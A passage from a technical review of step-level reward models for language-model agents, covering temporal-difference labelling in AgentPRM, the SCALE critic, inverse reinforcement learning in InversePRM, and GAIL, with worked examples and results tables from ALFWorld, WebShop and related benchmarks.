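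This error doesn't affect the ranking of actions within a state, because the formula subtracts the same earlier value from all of them. But it makes progress scores from different states hard to compare. Oh and colleagues raise a similar objection to another family of reward models, whose derivation also assumes deterministic transitions. They point out that an agent can't predict what a user will reply or what a tool will return.

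### From predictions to labels

The change in predicted value from one step to the next, plus any reward, is the *temporal-difference residual*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_\phi(s_t,a_t) - M_\phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Because the effects of a step may only become visible later, Xi and colleagues also add up the residuals of later steps, with weights that shrink with distance. This is *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used to teach simulated robots to walk. The label is the previous step's score plus the estimated advantage:

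$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k} \qquad\qquad \hat{Q}_t = M_\phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) + \hat{A}_t$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later residuals count. The last step of a run gets the outcome as its label. The formula as written would count a success twice in that step's residual, because it adds the outcome to the model's own prediction of the outcome. The natural correction is to use the outcome as the final value and add no separate reward.

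Suppose there is no discount, the model scores the previous step 0.3 and the current step 0.5, and then the episode ends. The current residual is 0.2. The final one is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after a success and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 after a failure. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the labels for the current step are

$$0.3 + 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.975 \quad \text{(success)}$$
$$0.3 + 0.2 - 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.025 \quad \text{(failure)}$$

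At $\lambda = 0$ the label is 0.5 either way. With no discount, the whole procedure reduces to a simple rule:

$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\,M_\phi(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\hat{Q}_{t+1}$$

Each label is a weighted average of the model's current score for the step and the label of the next step. At $\lambda = 0$, the label is just the current score, so the model learns nothing about any step except the last. Ordinary one-step temporal-difference learning avoids this problem because it makes a new prediction after the environment responds, so information about the outcome still moves back one step per update. Xi's version uses the action's score in place of the value of the state it leads to, and therefore needs a $\lambda$ above zero.

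### What λ trades

A low $\lambda$ makes the label depend less on luck but more on the model's mistakes. In the same example, suppose the true chance of success after the current step is 0.6, so the model's score of 0.5 is too low. Over many runs, this step would get the following labels.

| $\lambda$ | Label after success | Label after failure | Average label | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
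| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.595 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.49 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the label is the outcome of the run, which is right on average but very noisy. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise but lets errors in the value function bias the label. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because an algorithm with biased estimates can settle on a poor solution however much data it has. They also note that a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

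The table describes a step just before the end. For a step $k$ steps before the last, the outcome has weight $\lambda^k$ in the label, and the model's scores make up the rest. Xi and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.95$ and limit WebShop runs to six actions, so the outcome's weight never falls below 0.77 there. In their 20-action tasks it can fall to 0.38. They present GAE as a way to reduce the high variance of temporal-difference methods, but high variance is usually the weakness of Monte Carlo labels. Because $\lambda$ is so near 1, their WebShop labels are close to Monte Carlo labels based on a single run.

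The high $\lambda$ also means that, in practice, the progress loss mostly discourages abrupt changes in score along a run. In the successful run above, the model's score rose by 0.2 between the previous step and the current one, but the label rises by only 0.034, from 0.941 to 0.975. Discouraging abrupt changes may be useful in itself. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal differences specifically to make reward models smoother, and reports improvements of up to 6.6% with best-of-N and up to 23.7% with tree search.

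Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning disagree about how much to rely on a model's own predictions. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against a low $\lambda$ because of the bias and sets it to 1 throughout. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, most training methods use complete outcomes by default, and it is an open question whether deeper use of predicted values would work better.

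### Results on three tasks

Xi and colleagues tested the method on WebShop and two other text environments, BabyAI and TextCraft. In BabyAI, an agent moves through a grid of rooms with keys, doors, balls and boxes. In TextCraft, it makes Minecraft items by following recipes, often after crafting the ingredients. The agents began with SFT on 300 demonstrations.

The two baseline reward models were an ORM and a value-only model trained to predict the run's final reward at every step. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with beam search. In "8×8" search, the agent keeps eight partial runs and tries eight next actions from each. The scores are success rates, except in BabyAI, where they are average rewards.

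| Task (test queries) | Search | ORM | Value-only | Xi's AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (100) | 2×2 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
| | 4×4 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 72.5 |
| | 8×8 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (90) | 2×2 | 83.9 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
| | 4×4 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| | 8×8 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (97) | 2×2 | 38.1 | 39.1 | 47.4 |
| | 4×4 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 51.5 |
| | 8×8 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

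In the widest WebShop search, AgentPRM's leads of 19 points over the ORM and 21.5 points over the value-only model are too large to be due to the choice of test queries. The other leads are less certain. With about 100 queries, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points. The 12-point lead on TextCraft is 12 more solved tasks out of 97, and the lead over the value-only model in the widest BabyAI search is less than one point.

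Results were more mixed with the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. In 2×2 search on BabyAI, the value-only model beat AgentPRM by 84.6 to 82.9. In 2×2 search on WebShop, AgentPRM reached 30.5, while an agent fine-tuned on its own successful runs scored 39.0 in a single attempt without search. On TextCraft, an agent fine-tuned the same way scored 32.9, and AgentPRM matched that score only with the widest search.

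To test the progress loss separately, Xi and colleagues trained the 3B reward model without it. Performance fell with every sampling method they tried. This tests the progress loss better than the comparison with the value-only model does, because that model was also trained on different labels.

### The cost of labelling

Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with Monte Carlo labels, which they made by taking one run per task and sampling 16 continuations from each of its steps. This used 1.9 times as many tokens as their own method on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI.

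The saving should grow with the length of the task. If continuations are as long as the rest of the original run, the Monte Carlo version needs about twice as many steps as 16 separate runs on a five-step task, and almost 15 times as many on a 30-step task. (The paper's headline claim of an eightfold gain in efficiency is about something else, namely how many runs the agent has to sample at test time.)

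Agents also performed slightly better with the temporal-difference labels. On WebShop, they scored 74.0 versus 72.0 with best-of-64 and 76.0 versus 70.5 with 8×8 search. On BabyAI, they scored 89.8 versus 88.3 with 8×8 search.

However, the Monte Carlo version was a weak baseline. It used the "any success" rule, although averaging the same continuations would have kept much more of the information without extra sampling. The rule may not fully explain the gap, which was wider on grade-school mathematics (74.7 to 65.0 with best-of-64), where "any success" labels should do less harm. Variety may also have contributed, since the Monte Carlo model was trained on steps from only one original run per task and the other model on steps from 16.

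### Final scores and step scores

In the best-of-N experiments, Xi and colleagues rank complete runs by the score of the last step. The training label for that step is the outcome itself, so AgentPRM acts as an outcome model, and these experiments don't test its scores for earlier steps. The beam-search results are better evidence that those scores are useful, because beam search has to choose between unfinished runs.

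The reinforcement learning test has the same limitation, because the reward for each run was again the score of its final step. Xi and colleagues trained the 3B agent with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, and found that it improved faster and more steadily with AgentPRM than with the other reward models. This shows that AgentPRM can replace the environment's success check, which these simulators provide anyway, but not whether rewarding individual steps makes an agent learn faster.

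Oh and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they retrained AgentPRM on 8,000 WebShop runs with Qwen2.5-7B, as a baseline for their own method. With best-of-8 on 100 tasks, it reached 33.0% success, compared with 31.0% for the average sampled run and 45.0% for a perfect selector. A 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on mathematical reasoning reached 35.0%. In Xi's experiments, best-of-8 on WebShop gave the smaller 3B model 64.5%, compared with 46.0% for a single attempt after SFT. Differences in training could explain part of the discrepancy, since Oh and colleagues updated only small sets of added weights rather than the whole model. A two-point gap on 100 tasks is only two tasks, so their result is weak evidence in either direction.

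### Critics that predict success

PPO's learned value function, the *critic*, also estimates step values from single runs. Liu, Kai and colleagues (October 2026) examined in *From Outcomes to Steps* whether critics can tell good actions from bad ones. They stopped agents partway through ALFWorld and WebShop tasks, sampled several possible next actions, and ran the task to the end several times from each one. They then compared the critic's ranking of the actions with the ranking by average return.

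The critic ranked actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the task, and at the longest distances it did little better than chance. This matters for any method that learns from final outcomes, because the effects of early steps are the hardest to see. Part of the decline may come from the test itself. Early actions often differ little in their true chance of success, so a test ranking based on a few runs will contain mistakes, and even a perfect critic would appear to make errors.

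Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic. One output still predicts the return, and the new one predicts $p_t$, the probability that the agent will complete the task given the history so far. The training label for $p_t$ is simply the final outcome, 1 or 0, at every step of the run. SCALE then computes credit for an action from the changes in $p$ that follow it:

$$\hat{A}^S_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} \lambda_S^{\,l}\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l})$$

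with the last $p$ set to the outcome. Xi's AgentPRM mixes its own predictions into the training labels. SCALE trains on outcomes alone and uses its predictions only afterwards, to divide the credit between steps, so an early mistake by the critic doesn't become part of its own training data.

SCALE also doesn't need a deterministic environment. It predicts success again after each response from the environment, so when the agent opens a cabinet and finds a cup, the credit goes to opening the cabinet. In runs where the cabinet is empty, the same action gets negative credit. If the predictions are accurate, these credits average to the action's true advantage.

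Inaccurate predictions bias the average credit, but Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the bias. If 20 steps remain, $\lambda_S$ is 0.95 and no prediction is off by more than 0.1, the expected credit is off by at most 0.062. The expected credit then ranks two actions correctly if their chances of success differ by more than 0.125. Many early choices in a long task probably change the chance of success by less than that.

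SCALE therefore gives the new credit less weight when the predictions are poor:

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^V_t + \beta\, c\, \hat{A}^S_t$$

where $\hat{A}^V_t$ is PPO's usual advantage and $c$ is a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the product of two measures. One compares the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, with the score from always predicting the average success rate. The other is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. If half the runs succeed, always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a critic that scores 0.15 gets 0.4 on the first measure. Provided its predictions are right on average, it also gets 0.4 on the second, so $c = 0.16$.

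The two measures differ only when the predictions are too high or too low overall, so they overlap more than this design suggests. Neither tests whether the critic can rank actions. A critic could do well on both by recognising which tasks are easy, even if it couldn't tell a good command from a bad one.

In the main experiments, SCALE raised the ALFWorld success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 93.4%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary PPO. The milestone method of Wang, Yan and colleagues, which needs hand-written rules for subgoals, reached 91.4% overall but did better than SCALE on tasks with two objects (92.9% compared with 82.6%). SCALE also had the highest success rate on WebShop, 78.1%, but its average score of 85.3 was below the 86.4 of CAPO, another critic-based method.

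Liu and colleagues tested SCALE with parts removed, using Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. BFCL-v4 tests function calls, and AppWorld tests how well an agent works across simulated apps. The scores are averages over four attempts per task.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| No success credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
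| No success prediction | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| Credit from one-step changes only | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

Using only the immediate change in predicted success ($\lambda_S = 0$) was worse than using no success credit at all. This supports the advice against a low $\lambda$, at least for critics that learn alongside the policy. The benefit of predicting success is less clear. Without that prediction, SCALE as described should be the same as ordinary PPO, yet this version scored 7 points higher than PPO on BFCL-v4 and 13 points higher on AppWorld. Some of SCALE's advantage over PPO must therefore come from another difference in training.

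## Inferring a step reward from expert demonstrations

Rollout averages and temporal differences both start from a grade for the finished run. Sometimes there are no grades, only recorded runs by an expert. SFT can train the agent to copy these runs, but gives it little guidance after a mistake the expert never made.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from expert demonstrations, and the agent then practises in the environment with that reward. This practice matters because an agent that learns only from fixed demonstrations can't explore behaviour that they don't contain, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains.

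Choudhury applies this idea to language-model agents in InversePRM, which trains a PRM to predict action values, as Choudhury's AgentPRM does, but from demonstrations.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

IRL looks for a reward under which the expert does at least as well as any other policy. A reward of 0 for every action passes this test, because all policies then do equally well. In a task that always lasts the same number of steps, any other constant passes too. So does a reward of 1 for whatever the expert did in each state and 0 for everything else, which adds nothing to the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use both examples to show how little an expert's best actions reveal. (ALFWorld runs end when the task is complete, so a constant does have an effect there. A reward of −1 per step favours finishing quickly,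 and +1 favours never finishing.)

More detailed data only partly solve the problem. Suppose the expert chooses better actions more often, and we know the exact probability of every choice. We could still take any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the expert's behaviour stays the same. The change raises the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the gaps between actions don't move.

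Suppose an agent has to pick up a cup and store it, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be −1 while the agent holds the cup and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0 | 0.9 |
| Store the cup | 1 | 0 |
| Put the cup back down | 0 | −1 |
| Wait with the cup in hand | 0 | −0.1 |

The best plan from the start has a value of 0.9 under both rewards. Once the cup is in hand, storing it immediately is worth 0.1 more than waiting one step, again under both. No number of demonstrations in this kitchen could distinguish the two rewards, although one is given for finishing the task and the other for starting it.

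The difference matters when the environment changes. In a kitchen where the cup often slips, an agent with the changed reward would receive 0.9 for every failed attempt to pick it up, while the original reward would not reward these failures.

Cao and colleagues explain the size of the ambiguity by counting unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the expert's choice probabilities give only $k-1$ independent numbers per state because they must sum to 1. That leaves one unknown per state, $\Phi$. Demonstrations under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, would determine the reward up to a constant.

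Another solution is to fix one reward per state in advance. Kang gives an example from economics, a model of when to replace bus engines, in which the cost of a new engine is known. An agent in a kitchen has no obvious equivalent to this known cost. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the rewards that fit. The result is unique, but it isn't necessarily the expert's reward.

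The ambiguity does little harm when a PRM only ranks actions within a state, because adding $\Phi(s)$ to every action's score doesn't change the ranking. It matters when comparing scores from different states or reusing the reward elsewhere.

### Margins, probabilities and games

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the problem, suggests choosing the reward that best separates the expert from other policies. This excludes a reward that is 0 everywhere whenever some other reward gives the expert a higher return than the other policies.

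Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe a well-known version by Abbeel and Ng. The reward is a weighted sum of features that a person has chosen. If $\mu_E$ contains the expert's average feature totals and $\mu_j$ those of the $j$-th policy the learner has tried, the method picks the weights $w$ that solve

$$\max_{\|w\| \leq 1} \; \min_j \; w^\top(\mu_E - \mu_j)$$

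It then trains a new policy on this reward, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is close to zero.

Suppose one feature records whether a run included holding a cup, and another whether it included heating something. The expert does each in 90% of runs. The first learner heats something just as often but holds a cup in only 40% of runs, so all the weight goes to holding a cup. The next learner holds a cup in 90% of runs but heats something in only 10%. The weights become about 0.85 for holding a cup and 0.53 for heating, and the expert scores 0.42 higher than each learner. If the method dropped the first learner from the list, all the weight would move to heating, and a later learner could again hold a cup too rarely.

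In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) replaced hand-chosen features with a language model's internal representations. They trained a model to avoid toxic language using a known reward, then tried to recover that reward from the model's outputs. In a small demonstration with sentences such as "The {entity} is {adjective}", the recovered reward reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. But the method learned from pairs of non-toxic and toxic outputs with the better output in each pair already identified, which is information that demonstrations alone don't provide.

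Maximum-entropy IRL makes a stronger assumption about the expert. In a deterministic environment, it takes the probability of a trajectory to be

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible trajectories. A trajectory with 2 more points of reward is then about 7.4 times as likely. If the reward were 0 everywhere, the expert would be just as likely to wander around the kitchen as to heat the cup. A few successful demonstrations are enough to make that implausible. However, the choice of $\Phi$ remains open, since Kang's proof covers experts who choose actions with this kind of randomness.

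Training raises the reward on the expert's trajectories and lowers it on trajectories predicted from the current reward. These changes cancel out when the predicted behaviour has the same average features as the expert's. In environments with chance events, the simple formula treats lucky outcomes as part of the expert's plan. Osa and colleagues describe a later version, maximum causal entropy, that corrects this by making each choice depend only on what has happened so far.

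A language-model agent has too many possible trajectories to compute $Z$ exactly. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for mathematics and coding problems by sampling solutions from the current policy. It weights each sample by $e^{R(\tau)}/\pi(\tau)$ to correct for the policy producing some solutions more often than the reward predicts. The paper presents the method as learning from expert trajectories alone, but the algorithm also uses an outcome reward and computes these weights for samples that failed.

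InversePRM starts from a third formulation, a game between a reward and a policy:

$$\min_\pi \max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert. Each reward update widens the gap between the expert's reward and the learner's, and each policy update narrows it. As in the cup-and-heating example, the reward has to separate the expert from all the learner's past policies, not only the latest.

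In this basic form of the game, whenever the expert scores higher, scaling up the reward increases the difference without limit (multiplying the reward by ten makes the difference ten times larger). InversePRM replaces the raw difference with a classifier's loss, which improves less and less as scores grow.

### Writing the reward as a difference of action values

The game produces a one-step reward, but a PRM should also account for what happens later. Choudhury considers the obvious approach impractical because it puts the whole AgentPRM procedure inside another loop. Each pass of that loop would infer a new reward, learn its action values from new rollouts, and improve the policy.

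The definition of the action value offers a shortcut. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s',a')]$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s',a')]$$

The expectation is over the environment's response and the policy's next action $a'$. If the policy always stores a cup once it has one, and success is worth 1, picking up the cup has a value of 0.9 and storing it has a value of 1. The difference for picking it up is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, which is correct because that step earns nothing by itself. The last action has no successor, so its reward is its entire value, 1.

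InversePRM can therefore learn $Q$ directly and use the difference wherever the game calls for $r$. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, prove that this loses no possible rewards. For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one action-value function and vice versa. (Their version adds a bonus for randomness to the values.)

IQ-Learn takes the idea further by deriving the policy from $Q$ as well, with each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. This turns the game into a single optimisation problem. However, computing the probabilities requires summing $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over every available action, and a language model has far too many possible replies for that. InversePRM keeps a separate policy and continues to alternate between updating it and updating $Q$.

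One disadvantage of learning $Q$ instead of $r$ is that a value function may not transfer to an environment with different dynamics, whereas a reward can, as Osa and colleagues note. Another is that InversePRM's values are specific to one policy, so they become outdated whenever the agent improves.

### Training the classifier

In each round of InversePRM, the current policy, $\pi_{i-1}$, first acts in the environment. Its transitions go into a negative set, along with those of all earlier policies. The positive set contains the expert's transitions and stays the same size. The PRM then learns to tell the two sets apart, and the policy trains on the PRM's scores with online DPO and a KL penalty, as in AgentPRM.

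Before training the PRM, the method replaces the next action in every transition, including expert transitions, with a new sample from $\pi_{i-1}$. The reward formula requires this because $Q^\pi$ is defined for the case where $\pi$ chooses all later actions. With the original next actions, a single function would have to represent the value of continuing with the expert for positive examples and with various old policies for negative ones, which it can't do.

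Resampling also prevents a shortcut. If the next action $a'$ came from the expert in the positive set and from learners in the negative set, the classifier could recognize the expert by the style of $a'$ and ignore the step it is supposed to score.

The new actions require no steps in the environment, but the model still has to generate them. Choudhury used 10,000 trajectories on each side, which would mean roughly 270,000 new actions per round if the trajectories were about as long as the test runs.

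The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry loss and

$$\Delta = Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,Q_\phi(s',a')$$

Expert transitions have the label 1 and learner transitions the label 0. The standard loss for this task, binary cross-entropy, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big]$$

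where $\mathcal{D}^+$ is the expert's set and $\mathcal{D}^-$ the learners'.

Choudhury's paper prints a plus sign before the second term, both in the text and in the algorithm. This must be a mistake. The second term is a logarithm that falls without limit as $\sigma(\Delta)$ approaches 1, so minimising the printed formula would push the learners' scores up as well as the expert's. That contradicts Choudhury's description, in which the difference rises along expert trajectories and falls along learner ones. Kang derives the usual form by maximising the log-likelihood of the labels, which gives both terms the same sign. Turning this into a loss makes both negative.

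Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and the PRM scores an expert's action 0.8 and the next action 0.5. It scores a learner's action and the next action 0.6 each.

| Transition | $\Delta$ | $\sigma(\Delta)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.59 | −log 0.59 = 0.53 |
| Learner | 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.51 | −log(1 − 0.51) = 0.72 |

The learner's loss is higher because the classifier gives the learner's transition a slightly better than even chance of coming from the expert. If the learner's difference rose to 1, the learner's loss would rise to 1.31. With the printed plus sign, the same rise in the difference would lower the total loss.

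### What the classifier learns

With equal numbers of expert and learner transitions, the best possible classifier's score before applying $\sigma$ is the logarithm of the ratio between a transition's frequency in the expert's data and its frequency in the learner's. Kang gives this result for adversarial IRL in general. The inferred reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ for a transition the expert makes three times as often as the learner, and 0 for one they make equally often.

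The inferred reward therefore measures how typical a step is of the expert, and the PRM predicts the total of this reward over later steps. Unlike in AgentPRM, a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success. The classifier can also reward useless habits that the expert has and the learner doesn't. An action includes written reasoning, so the classifier might reward the expert's phrasing as well as its decisions. Choudhury's experiments don't test for this.

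If training adjusts both scores in $\Delta$, as the formula implies, the loss also trains the PRM to prefer the expert's action in each state to the one the current agent would have chosen. In the example, the expert transition pushes the score of the expert's action up with a strength of 0.41 and the score of the sampled next action down with a strength of 0.37. The expert's following transition starts from that same next state and pushes up the score of the expert's action there. If the sampled action is the same as the expert's, the two pushes on its score nearly cancel.

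In states that only the learner reaches, the demonstrations contain no expert action whose score the loss could raise. The loss lowers the score of the learner's recorded action and raises the score of a new action sampled from the current policy. In the first round, both actions come from the same policy, so these changes also nearly cancel on average. The PRM can then rank actions in such a state only by generalising from similar states in the demonstrations.

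Chance adds some noise, because each transition contains only one of the possible next states. Suppose opening a cabinet is worth 0.4, and the next action is worth 0.9 if the cup is inside and 0.1 if it isn't. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the difference is $0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = -0.41$ when the agent finds the cup and $0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = +0.31$ when it doesn't, so finding the cup looks worse than not finding it. If the cup is there 43% of the time, these differences average to 0, which is the correct reward for opening the cabinet.

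Averaging the losses gives a slightly wrong answer, although averaging the differences would give the right one. Kang describes this problem for squared losses and shows that more data doesn't remove it. The classifier has the same problem because its loss is also curved. The effect is small in the cabinet example, where the expected loss for an expert transition is 0.71, compared with 0.69 if the classifier were given the average. It would be larger if the scores had a wider range, which is possible because the loss doesn't keep them between 0 and 1.

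### Results on ALFWorld

Choudhury ran InversePRM for two rounds on ALFWorld, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B policy as AgentPRM. The demonstrations were 10,000 runs by a larger model. The comparison includes a policy trained by SFT on those runs and the first two rounds of AgentPRM. (The numbers of games again follow from the percentages.)

| Policy | Success | Games solved, of 134 | Average actions |
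|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 91.0% | 122 | 11.9 |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 63.4% | 85 | 13.9 |
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 87 | 14.9 |
| InversePRM, round 1 | 82.8% | 111 | 13.1 |
| InversePRM, round 2 | 86.6% | 116 | 12.5 |
| AgentPRM, round 1 | 73.9% | 99 | 14.0 |
| AgentPRM, round 2 | 85.8% | 115 | 12.6 |

InversePRM's final policy solved 31 more games than SFT on the same demonstrations, far more than chance would explain, and came within six games of the expert. Most of the remaining gap was in tasks with two objects, where it solved 11 of 17 games and the expert solved 16. The starting policy had solved six of these games, and the total stayed at six after the first round and rose to 11 after the second.

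InversePRM's lead over AgentPRM is less secure. It was 12 games after one round, which could partly be luck, and only one game after two rounds. AgentPRM then reached 88.1% in its third round. The demonstrations seem to have sped up learning without improving final performance. Choudhury also describes InversePRM as more sample-efficient because AgentPRM used 70,000 rollouts, but this comparison leaves out the work of producing an expert.

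The trained PRM helped much less when it only selected actions than when it was used to train the policy. Choosing the best of up to 32 drafts from the starting policy raised success from 64.9% to 69.0%. Training the policy with the same PRM raised it to 82.8%, and choosing among the trained policy's drafts raised it to 88.0%. Selection can't help if none of the drafts is good, and Choudhury concludes that the quality of the policy matters more than the number of drafts.

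### Recovery from mistakes, or a better place to start

According to Choudhury, InversePRM outperforms SFT mainly because a policy trained only to copy the expert struggles to recover once it leaves the expert's path. InversePRM acts in the environment during training, so it can learn to correct its mistakes.

Earlier work on the expert itself supports the first half of this explanation. In *Better than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ALFWorld by letting it act and having GPT-4o correct its failed runs. One round of SFT on data that included these corrections raised its success rate from 65.7% to 91.0%, so SFT can evidently work well when the data cover the agent's own mistakes. This result isn't exactly comparable to InversePRM's SFT baseline, because Llama-3-8B is larger than the baseline's model and GPT-4o had extra information about each game.

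It is unclear whether InversePRM teaches agents to recover from mistakes. It learns only from the expert's runs and the learner's, without corrections, so its loss contains no example of a good next step after a mistake the expert never made. The agent might have learned to recover by generalising from the expert's states, or it might have made fewer mistakes. Starting agents just after a mistake and measuring how often they still succeed would distinguish these possibilities, but Choudhury doesn't report such a test.

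Choudhury also suggests that demonstrations help with exploration, since AgentPRM must otherwise find successful strategies by trial and error. Another of Choudhury's experiments supports this. Success peaked at 82%, instead of 73.9%, when half the states in AgentPRM's first policy update came from the expert's runs. The PRM in that experiment had learned from outcomes, and nothing else about the training changed. So training on states from successful runs may account for much of the benefit of demonstrations, even when no reward is inferred from them.

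The SFT baseline is also weaker than it could be, because it had only the demonstrations. InversePRM also had a policy already trained with SFT and two rounds of practice in the environment. Comparing InversePRM with an agent that used the same practice to learn a simple one-step reward would show how much the difference of action values contributes.

### Where the expert came from

InversePRM learns without outcome rewards, but its expert was trained with outcome information. The expert's scores match those of the first-round policy in Choudhury and Sodhi's experiments, including the results for each type of task. GPT-4o corrected that policy's failed training runs, which required knowing which runs had failed. GPT-4o also had a list of the important objects, their locations and the optimal actions for each game. The demonstrations therefore already incorporated much of the information that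 a success check provides.

GPT-4o solved only 65.7% of the games without this extra information, so the expert is much better than the model used to train it. A team with a new environment would need a similar source of hidden information, a person who can do the task, or a model that is already good at it.

How the expert uses hidden information also matters. Choudhury and Sodhi told GPT-4o to give corrections that made sense given what the agent had seen. If the agent hadn't found the mug, the correction might be to search the likely places rather than walk straight to the right cabinet. They compared teachers that relied on hidden information to different degrees. Success was 73.1% with very little use, 91% with a moderate amount, and 5.2% with the most. Demonstrations from an expert that always knew where to look would probably cause the same problem for InversePRM, because the classifier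 would reward lucky guesses that the agent can't reproduce.

The demonstrations may also include failures. Choudhury defines them as successful actions but describes sampling 10,000 runs from the expert without mentioning a filter. The expert succeeded 96.4% of the time on familiar types of rooms, so an unfiltered set would contain roughly 360 failed runs labeled 1.

InversePRM chooses its final policy with a validation set, but this probably made no difference here because the second and last round was also the better one.

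Choudhury tested the method only in ALFWorld. Most other evidence for learning step rewards from demonstrations comes from reasoning tasks. Wu and colleagues tested rePIRL on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an adversarial method to find where a chain of reasoning first goes wrong. In those tasks, the next state is the text so far plus what the model adds, whereas an agent's next state also depends on the environment, such as what is inside a cabinet it opens.

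## Rewarding actions that resemble or predict the expert's

InversePRM, Choudhury's method for learning from demonstrations, infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and then trains the agent on it. If the aim is only to imitate the expert, the reward can be simpler. Some methods reward the agent when a classifier labels its actions as the expert's. Others reward written reasoning that makes the expert's next action more likely. In principle, neither kind requires checking whether the agent succeeded at the task, but both rely on the expert's action being right.

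### Learning to pass for the expert

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, pointed out that many IRL methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they update the reward, although users often want only the policy. They described the policy by its *occupancy measure*, $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. They proved that if the reward can take any form, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Only one policy has that measure, even though many rewards fit the same demonstrations.

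An exact match isn't useful in practice. With a finite set of demonstrations, the agent would have to avoid every state and action that happens not to occur in them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, therefore trains a classifier, the *discriminator* $D$, to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trains the policy to make this difficult:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

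The first expectation is over the agent's pairs and the second over the expert's, whose occupancy measure is $\rho_E$. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the method favours randomness. Here, $D$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the agent, so $\log D$ is a cost. Many later papers swap the labels, so that $D$ is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert and $\log D$ is a reward.

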